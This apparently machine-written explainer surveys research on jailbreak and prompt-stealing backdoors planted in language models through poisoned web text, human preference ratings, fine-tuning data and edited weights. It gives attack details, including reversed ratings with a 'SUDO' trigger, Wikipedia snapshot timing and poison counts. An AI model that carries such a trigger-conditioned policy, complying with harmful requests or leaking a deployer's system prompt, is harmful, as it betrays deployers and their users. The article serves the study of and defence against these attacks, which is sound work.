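# Jailbreak and prompt-stealing backdoors planted through training data

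## What a backdoor in a language model is

A backdoor in a language model is a rule, learned in training, that makes the model behave differently when its input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger and is usually a string of text. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. In a jailbreak backdoor, the payload is compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the trigger "SUDO", named after the Unix command that gives a user administrator's rights. A chatbot that normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb will explain it if the user adds "SUDO" to the end of the request. In a prompt-stealing backdoor, the payload is repeating the text the model has been given. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of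 a service whose hidden instructions contain the secret "1234". A user asks for the capital of France, adds the trigger, and receives the hidden instructions, including the secret. Both models would appear normal when the trigger is absent.

The idea of a backdoor predates chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to a Trojan (a common synonym for backdoor) that Geigel hid in a neural network in 2013, while the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) starts from BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues on image classifiers. Researchers then applied the method to small text classifiers, where, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, a rare word in the input produced a wrong label. Once language models wrote text instead of labelling it, the payload could be a general pattern of behaviour. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted a jailbreak backdoor in chat models through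 the human ratings used to train them.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a model family from 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next one.

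Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus of text, mostly from the web. These corpora contain trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to check every document. After pre-training, the model has learned a great deal of information and will continue almost any text, including harmful text.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the example pipeline from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model keeps predicting tokens but on a much smaller set of carefully written answers. The developer then trains it on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn high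 scores, which means an annotator who submits false ratings can do damage. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. During these stages, the developer also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of them.

Current pipelines are often longer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four post-training stages for the largest Qwen3 models: fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, a second round of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning across more than 20 kinds of task. A model may therefore be trained on a poisoned example at one stage and go through several more stages before anyone uses it.

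After training, a deployer builds a service on the model and usually places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. The system prompt may set a tone or a task, and it may also contain private information. NIST notes that deployers can regard it as a commercial secret. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents as text in a single context, so its reply can repeat the system prompt.

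### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Write x for the input, y for the output, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) if T is not in x

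The baseline distribution is the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution is the behaviour the attacker wants. Either can be a fixed reply or vary with the request. In one test case from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the target is a single hostile sentence, whatever the user asks. In another, it is insecure code, which has to vary with the request.

For a jailbreak backdoor, the target distribution resembles that of a model that never learned to refuse. On harmless requests, the model's output distribution should then be nearly the same with or without the trigger, so someone who happened to type the trigger before asking for a recipe might notice nothing. For a prompt-stealing backdoor, the target distribution puts most of its probability on a copy of the context, so the attacker can plant the backdoor without knowing whose system prompt it will expose.

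*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small but complete example. A language model learns to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions. If a user says that the capital of Peru may be Quito, it answers Lima. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model agrees that the capital is Quito whenever the phrase is present, and nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase.

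The condition "T is in x" is simpler than what models actually learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of a trigger's tokens and counted how often the payload still appeared. In the smallest model they tried, gemma-3-270m, one of the five tokens was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded at high rates to three or more, and Phi-4-mini-instruct was less sensitive to fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size. A trigger also need not be a fixed string. The survey *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, and *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which the trigger is split into pieces across a conversation. It also cites a case in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, which the condition doesn't cover because nothing in the input changes.

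### Three measures and a worked example

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) scores a backdoor with three percentages. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model behaves as it should. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves as it should. An attacker who wants a reliable and inconspicuous backdoor aims for 100% on all three.

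Suppose that a tester who knows the trigger has 200 harmful requests and puts each of them to the model in three versions:

| Version of the request | Complied | Refused | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 184 | 16 | Attack success rate: 184/200 = 92% |
| Without any trigger | 4 | 196 | Clean accuracy: 196/200 = 98% |
| With a similar but wrong trigger | 30 | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 170/200 = 85% |

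The attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the clean accuracy. A model with no safety training might comply with all 200 triggered requests, an attack success rate of 100%, and have no backdoor, because it would also comply with the other versions of those requests. In the example, the evidence of a backdoor is that the trigger raises compliance from 2% to 92%. Near-trigger accuracy measures how narrow the learned rule is. Here the model complies with 30 requests that contain a wrong trigger, compared with 4 that contain none, so it has learned something looser than the exact string. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high. The models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and still refused when it was missing or slightly wrong.

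Figures with the same name are not always comparable across papers. Khilar reports a clean accuracy of about 0.88, which is the share of quiz questions that a small model answers correctly, with or without a backdoor. In a jailbreak test, the same figure would mean that the model complied with about one harmful request in eight without the trigger. Scores also depend on how the researchers decide whether the payload appeared. Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort replies into compliance and refusal, so its mistakes affect the score. In prompt stealing, a reply may repeat a third of the system prompt or all of it, so Zhang and colleagues measure the portion leaked instead of counting successes.

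### Neighbouring attacks

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack in which the user tries to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user leaves the training data alone and finds a role-play, an encoding or some other wording that safety training failed to cover. Someone who exploits a jailbreak backdoor also types a few words and gets a forbidden answer, so the two can look the same from the chat window, and NIST describes the backdoor's trigger as a universal jailbreak. But the trigger works because somebody taught the model to respond to it, while an ordinary jailbreak exploits a weakness left by oversight.

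Prompt injection also happens while the model is in use. Hostile text is mixed with the trusted instructions in the context, and the model follows it instead of doing what the deployer wanted. When that text is in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf, the injection is indirect, and the user may be its victim. An injected instruction has to state, in some form, what the model should do, whereas a backdoor trigger can be meaningless because the model has already learned in training how to respond to it. The two attacks can be combined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put a trigger on its own web pages so that a poisoned model that retrieved them would produce gibberish.

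A poisoned system prompt is closer to a backdoor in its effects, since it can change the answers every later user gets. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, describe attackers who rewrite the deployer's instructions through a software flaw, a compromised library or an intercepted connection. They assume that the model itself is intact, so the deployer can undo the attack by restoring the original prompt. That would not remove a backdoor, which is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is present in every copy of them.

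Data poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues altered pre-training data so that models would favour one product over another or hold a false belief, for instance that California is larger than Texas. They treat this as a separate kind of attack because it reaches any user who asks the question. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* counts as backdoors some attacks whose trigger is a meaning, such as any mention of a topic that the attacker has chosen. By the formula above, a false belief about Texas is also a policy conditional on a topic. A more practical test is who can set off the payload. People who know the trigger "SUDO" can use it deliberately, while anyone who asks about a common topic can receive a slanted answer without knowing about the attack. By that test, many topic-triggered attacks belong with the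 false beliefs.

### Two hard cases for the definition

Some odd phrases work as jailbreaks although nobody planted them. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, study suffixes that a computer search produces for a given model, and find that some work on many harmful requests that the search did not use. The formula, read literally, covers such a model because it refuses by default and complies when the suffix is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude this case by considering only conditional policies that arise from training on poisoned data.

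That condition is hard to check from outside. For a 2024 competition, Rando and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models and invited teams to find them. On one model, the winning team's string drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger, scoring −7.1 against −5.2 on a scale where lower means more harmful. The team reported that strings found this way shared no token with the real trigger. Another of the 12 entries also beat the planted trigger on that model, with −6.0, but no entry did on the other four. The winning team's result still shows that a working string is not yet evidence that somebody planted it.

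Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, extend the term further to "natural backdoors" in code models trained only on clean data. If a variable name occurs mostly with one label, the model may use the name as a shortcut and give that label wherever the name appears. They found such triggers to be common across 44 combinations of model, task and target, though weaker than planted ones. They distinguish these triggers from optimised strings because the model learned the association from its data. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but they too found their triggers by a search that optimised for wrong outputs, so further evidence about the training data is needed to tell a learned shortcut from a mere sensitivity. Their tasks, such as defect detection and code repair, also provide little evidence about refusals in chat models. For security purposes, it seems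 better to keep the condition that Bullwinkel and colleagues impose and treat unplanted phrases as a source of false alarms.

The opposite difficulty arises when a developer trains a conditional behaviour on purpose. Qwen3 models respond to two flags, /think and /no_think, which switch their step-by-step reasoning on and off. The developers taught the flags by fine-tuning on examples that contained them, and the model follows the last flag in a conversation. This behaviour has a trigger, a payload and specially made training data, and it would score highly as a backdoor on the three measures. It is not a backdoor in the security sense, because the developer wanted it and documented it for users. Gaperon-8B is harder to classify. Its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pre-training that switches the output from English to French, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent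 Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies it as a harmless backdoor. Nobody deceived the developers, but a deployer who had not read about the phrase would be in the same position as the victim of an attack, except that the payload is harmless.

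## Who could plant a backdoor, and through which data

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a list of what they assume about the attacker. For a backdoor, the assumptions that matter are what the attacker can change, knows and wants, and whom the attack harms. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can add documents with any content to a pre-training corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. This attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture and has no influence over post-training. An experiment that gives the attacker more power than this may succeed without showing that an outsider could do the same. Zhang and colleagues raise that doubt about *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

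The table applies the four assumptions to four people who could be in a position to plant a backdoor.

| Position | Can change | Knows | Likely aim | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of public web text | Pages that may end up in a pre-training corpus | Which public datasets exist, but little about any particular model | A way into whichever models train on the text | Developers that use the corpus, and their customers |
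| Paid annotator | Ratings, and in some jobs the questions too | The rating instructions | A way past one developer's refusals | That developer, and anyone hurt by the forbidden answers |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Whole examples, both question and answer | The format and purpose of the data | Control of models built for a particular task | Developers that use the dataset, and their customers |
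| Publisher of a ready-made model | All the weights | Everything about the model, but not who will install it | Control of the systems that run the model | Deployers and their users |

### Public web text

Until 2023, most papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get them there. They assumed that the attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, and that everyone who compiles or downloads the dataset is honest. They found a weakness in how datasets reach the people who train on them.

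Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures afresh, so a picture may have changed since the compilers looked at it. If the domain has expired, anyone can buy it and put something else at the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

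Snapshots are the more important case for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and instead offers periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers download for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies an article before they do, the vandalised version stays in that snapshot permanently. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, it ran on a public schedule and copied articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could predict roughly when it would reach a given article.

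They compared this timing with 18 months of edits and corrections, without making any edits themselves, and estimated that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses would lower that figure, while repeated attempts on the same article, which they left out of the calculation, would raise it. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

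Zhang and colleagues use the English estimate to argue that their 0.1% budget is within an outsider's reach. By their account, Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pre-training data of OLMo, an open language model, which gives:

0.065 × 0.043 = 0.0028, or about 0.28%

They report 0.27%, and either figure is nearly three times their budget. Both figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts. Carlini and colleagues counted articles, while the budget is a share of tokens, so the multiplication works only if the altered articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all of their text. The result also depends on the corpus. Carlini and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the Pile, an older corpus, at 1.5%, and the same calculation then gives just under 0.1%.

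The exact percentage may matter less than it seemed to in 2024, because Souly and colleagues have since used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. If that result holds for other payloads, an attacker needs a few hundred successful edits, regardless of what fraction of the corpus they make up.

Carlini and colleagues warned dataset maintainers, and by the 2024 revision of their paper, six image datasets had published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. The most popular download tool could check them. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, so enforcing the check would have discarded most of the usable data.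 Three large datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot to include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for waiting five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would help much with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, because it has no trusted earlier copy to compare with and no editors who correct its pages.

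In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, a web author who gets text into the corpus still can't choose when in training the poisoned documents are used, and doesn't know the model's architecture or how it divides text into tokens. The attacker also doesn't know the chat format, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. In their experiments, the poisoned documents never used the finished chatbot's format, so the backdoor had to carry over from one format to another. The attacker also has no part in post-training, when the developer later trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

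### Annotators and suppliers of fine-tuning data

People who can alter post-training data avoid most of these handicaps, since the datasets are smaller, the format is usually known, and less training follows. Zhang and colleagues accept that this access allows stronger attacks but consider it less practical, because companies often check their alignment data by hand. That argument is convincing for a large developer's private data, but weaker for a small team that downloads an open dataset and trains on it without checking it.

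Paid annotators already have the access that the 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr relied on. The harm an annotator could do depends on the job. An annotator who writes the questions as well as choosing between answers can insert a new trigger phrase. One who only chooses between answers cannot, but could still rate falsely whenever some feature of the existing questions appears. Annotators work under an account and usually a contract, so a developer that noticed the false ratings could probably find out who had submitted them. This makes the attack much riskier for an annotator than for someone who posts an anonymous web page.

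A supplier of fine-tuning data writes both the questions and the answers, and may have no relationship with the developer. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an article from the software company ServiceNow, describes the most direct route, in which an attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The article explains research on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by browsing the web or using other software. Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on recordings of agents at work.

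Boisvert and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to attack that process. An attacker could poison the recordings, supply a base model that already contains a backdoor, or tamper with the environment in which the developer makes the recordings. The third attack can turn a web author into a data supplier, because an agent that visits a manipulated page during recording can bring poison into the developer's own data. A developer that refuses all outside datasets would still be exposed.

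Microsoft has since studied the same supply chain for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. This is potentially worse than a jailbreak or a stolen prompt, because a coding agent often has permission to change files and run programs. The routes are the same, so a developer that accepts an unchecked dataset or checkpoint is no better protected when it builds a chatbot than when it builds a coding agent.

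### Ready-made models

An attacker who publishes a finished model has the strongest position of the four. They control every stage of training, can test the backdoor before release, and don't depend on someone else's pipeline to collect the poisoned text. They still have to persuade people to use the model.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrates the kind of backdoored model a user might receive. The author trained models to repair security flaws in code. They only make the repair on ordinary projects, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also add one line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so a reviewer has no odd phrase to search for. The added line is harmless, but a real attacker would presumably choose a harmful one.

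A different and already familiar danger on public model hubs is malicious code in the model file itself. Some file formats for saved models can contain program code that runs when somebody loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that security researchers found malicious files of this kind on public hubs, and that the industry responded with safer formats and scanners. Those defences do not examine what a model has learned, so a file can pass a malware scan and still have a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) draws the same distinction between malicious code and learned behaviour.

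Whoever publishes a backdoored model may not have planted the backdoor. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites work on backdoors in adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. Users merge adapters into other models and upload the results, so an honest publisher can pass on someone else's backdoor.

A publisher can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data by editing the finished model directly. Microsoft researchers did this with a technique called Lazarus, which the company announced in November 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in the network, was enough to give a capable agent a hidden payload. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method needs no retraining and that the agent behaves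 normally in standard safety evaluations.

Lazarus leaves the training data unchanged, so it is not data poisoning, and filtering the data would not prevent it. It also gives anyone with access to the stored weights the same opportunity to plant a backdoor as the model's publisher. Pogorelec notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too.

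Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous changes in edited weights. For such weights, *Model-as-a-Trojan* therefore goes too far when it argues that no inspection can distinguish a learned conditional rule from any other ability until the trigger appears. The Microsoft researchers also say that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. A deployer can make that comparison when someone has tampered with a well-known model, but there may be no clean original if the publisher trained the backdoor in from the start.

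### What has to happen before anyone is harmed

For poisoned web text to do harm, five things must happen. A developer collects the text, the filters let it through, the model learns the rule, the rule survives later training, and the attacker reaches a deployed copy of the model. If each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, then:

P(harm) = P(collected) × P(passes filters) × P(learned) × P(survives) × P(reached)

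If each step had a 50% chance of success, a number made up for illustration, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. That is low for one attempt on one model, but the risk is higher when several developers train on the same corpus, because one successful edit could then backdoor any of their models.

The steps are also less all-or-nothing than the formula suggests. A filter that removes half of the poisoned documents may or may not leave enough to plant the backdoor. A model can also learn a backdoor only partly, and a learned backdoor can partly survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that their prompt-stealing backdoor survived post-training, while their jailbreak backdoor left models that often produced incoherent text in response to the trigger and were no less safe than clean ones.

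The other attackers need fewer conditions to be met. The developer collects an annotator's ratings directly, though they may still have to pass quality checks. A supplier of fine-tuning data needs a developer to choose the dataset, but the backdoor then has fewer later stages to survive. The publisher of a ready-made model needs little more than for somebody to install it and for the trigger to be able to reach it.

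An attacker can easily send a trigger to a model that answers the public through a chat window. A model used only inside a company is harder to reach, though a trigger might still arrive in a document or web page that the model reads. A jailbreak backdoor is more useful on a model that its developer keeps behind an interface, where the attacker can change only the input. If the weights are public, the backdoor adds little, because anyone can try to train the refusals away.

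The main victim of a prompt-stealing attack is the deployer, who had no part in any of the earlier steps. For example, a travel company might build a booking assistant on a rented model and put its negotiating rules in the system prompt. The poisoned text may have entered the corpus years before the company wrote that prompt. A stranger then types the trigger into the assistant and reads the rules. The stranger can steal anything in that conversation's context, including documents the assistant has retrieved, but normally not other customers' conversations.

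The company never saw the training data, so it cannot filter the data or retrain the model. Its most dependable precaution is to keep secrets out of the model's context. The developer could have checked the data for poisoned examples, but a leaked prompt harms the developer much less than the company.

### Demonstrations and incidents

None of these sources documents a case in which an attacker planted a jailbreak or prompt-stealing backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. Researchers built the working backdoors described so far as demonstrations, in models they controlled. The Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B reached the public, but the model's own developers planted it.

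Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the first dataset, one domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in the second, LAION-400M. The search covered only one method of attack, included no text datasets and ended in 2022. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the newer method of editing weights.

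The malicious files on model hubs were real attacks, but they used ordinary code rather than learned behaviour. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI-driven attack with more than 17,000 recorded events, after which the company advised users to replace their access tokens. The break-in is not evidence of a planted backdoor, but it shows that a site where many developers download their data and models can be compromised.

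The closest report to a real poisoning is an unconfirmed first-person account, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months*. Its author says they uploaded a dataset with backdoored coding examples in October 2025, counted 2,400 downloads, and reported it themselves in April 2026, after which Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours. The author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data, so even if the account is true, it is evidence of at most the first of the five steps.

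It is debatable how reassuring the lack of known cases is. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, because victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to seek it. This is especially true of backdoors, because the theft of a system prompt would leave little trace beyond one strange conversation in the deployer's logs, and a deployer who noticed it would probably suspect an ordinary prompting attack first.

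## Jailbreak backdoors

A jailbreak backdoor is universal if its trigger makes the model comply with any request it would otherwise refuse, including requests on subjects absent from the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Earlier attackers had to decide in advance what the model should get wrong. Wan and colleagues, for instance, used about 100 poisoned examples to make a model write negatively about a chosen name. Someone with a universal trigger can decide what to request after training.

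The same trigger can also produce a narrower backdoor. When Rando and Tramèr put it only on conversations about murder, the finished model gave harmful answers to triggered questions about murder but rarely to those on other subjects. Universality therefore depends on how far the learned rule generalises. Researchers measure it on questions held out of the training data, because otherwise a model that had only memorised some harmful answers would appear to have a universal backdoor.

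Ordinary jailbreaks can be universal too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies uses "universal" only for methods that keep working throughout a harmful project requiring many exchanges with the model. Most backdoor experiments score single replies, so they provide little evidence about whether backdoors meet this stricter standard.

### How reversed ratings corrupt the reward model

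Rando and Tramèr assume the attacker is an annotator who both writes questions and rates answers. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds the trigger, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the less harmful one. Because the model generates the answers, the annotator never has to write a harmful one.

The developer uses these ratings to train the reward model, which gives a score r(p, x) to an answer x to a prompt p. Call the answer an honest annotator would prefer x_safe and the other one x_harm. The attack succeeds at this stage if the reward model satisfies two inequalities:

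r(p, x_harm) < r(p, x_safe)

r(p + trigger, x_harm) > r(p + trigger, x_safe)

The training procedure explains why reversed ratings have this effect. For each pair of answers, it tries to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)))

If the reward model scores the safe answer two points above the harmful one, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator chose the safe answer and 2.13 when the annotator reversed the rating. Widening the gap would reduce the first loss and increase the second. But if every reversed pair contains the trigger, the reward model can reduce both losses by scoring safe answers higher when the trigger is absent and harmful ones higher when it is present.

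To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr used Anthropic's public harmlessness data, about 42,500 conversations in which annotators had compared two answers. In a random share of the conversations, they added "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models from LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). The table gives each reward model's accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which it scored the safe answer higher.

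| Share of training pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, or 212 conversations, the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed near 74%, so a developer who tested it on ordinary pairs would have seen nothing wrong. With 5% poisoned, accuracy on triggered pairs was 28.2%, close to the 26% the model would score if the trigger reversed every judgement. The larger model was no more resistant. Six other trigger strings worked about as well as "SUDO", and poisoning the most harmful conversations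 worked little better than poisoning random ones.

### Why the chat model is harder to corrupt

A corrupted reward model harms nobody until the developer uses it to train a chatbot. In the pipeline of Rando and Tramèr, the chat model writes its own answers to the annotators' prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The main part of its objective is:

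r(p, x) − β · D_KL(new model, starting model)

The second term, weighted by β, is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Safe answers earn the higher reward on ordinary prompts, but harmful answers earn it on prompts with the trigger, so the training that teaches the model to be harmless also teaches it to answer harmfully when the trigger is present. This depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts. If the developer used new ones, the trigger would presumably never appear at this stage, and the chat model would not learn to respond to it.

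Rando and Tramèr gave the finished chat models 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. At both model sizes, the universal backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5% of the data, or around 2,100 conversations, ten times the number that had corrupted the reward model. At 3%, the attack worked if they poisoned only conversations about murder or ran the PPO stage for two epochs (complete passes through the data) instead of one. They regard 5% as probably impractical for a real attacker.

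Rando and Tramèr give several reasons why this step is harder. The attacker now controls only the prompts, because the chat model writes the answers and the reward model rates them. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model happens to produce one. More poisoned data helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its inverted judgements and by giving the chat model more triggered prompts on which to produce a harmful answer. They also suspect that the method tolerates a few false ratings because honest annotators often disagree. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably adds some resistance, though they did not test this.

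Two epochs of training at a 3% poisoning rate showed the chat model about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 in one epoch at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the reward model may also explain the result. The table shows that the 7B reward model was much less thoroughly inverted at 3% than at 5%, and the second epoch trained the chat model with that same reward model.

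These chat models were also crude by current standards. Rando and Tramèr call their training process brittle, and in the published samples the unpoisoned 7B model replies to some harmful questions with "Sorry, what?" The trigger made the answers more harmful, but the "safe" behaviour it removed was often confusion or evasion rather than the explicit refusals of a modern assistant.

Later studies suggest that the 5% threshold is specific to this pipeline. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, examined direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They produced harmful behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based methods. One would expect this difference if the reinforcement learning step had been the main obstacle.

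However, DPO does not remove the obstacle entirely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. After training, a Pythia model preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs and a Qwen model in 99.6%, but the attack had limited success on new prompts with both models. The researchers tentatively suggest that DPO widens the gap between two given answers without directly making the model likely to write the preferred one.

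Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so there is no reward model for an annotator to corrupt. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) still planted a jailbreak backdoor by adding about 200 poisoned prompts, around 2% of the training set, without changing the checking program. They tested five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, science and programming tasks. Attack success rates rose from 9–25% before training to 60–76% afterwards. Models trained only on clean data stayed close to their original rates, so reinforcement learning alone had not weakened the refusals.

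The trigger in that study is a long set of instructions, so it is easier to notice than a single word. Still, the result weakens the hope that reinforcement learning is inherently resistant to small amounts of poison. Guo and colleagues needed only one step, whereas the attacker in 2023 had to corrupt a reward model and then rely on it to corrupt the chatbot.

### Fine-tuning a model that already refuses

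Someone who supplies fine-tuning data can show the model exactly what to say when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already learned to refuse. Jailbreak backdoors are hard to study earlier in training because a model that has only been pre-trained will continue harmful text with or without a trigger, so Souly and colleagues chose other payloads for their pre-training experiments.

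They mixed three kinds of examples:

- ordinary questions with helpful answers
- harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals
- harmful questions with the trigger, followed by harmful answers

Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of the second and third kinds. They took the harmful questions from an existing test set and had another language model write variations on it. They discarded questions that Llama did not refuse, as well as training questions that resembled the test questions. They had GPT-4o check that the harmful answers complied and that the refusals were actual refusals.

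Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved correctly on all requests without a trigger and on 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger.

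That model also got worse in other ways, but the poison was apparently not the cause. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, while the score of a model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50%. It refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6% before fine-tuning, and the unpoisoned model refused 29%. A deployer who noticed such changes could easily attribute them to the fine-tuning itself.

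Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but they could not determine why because OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works.

### Why fine-tuning alone failed in 2023

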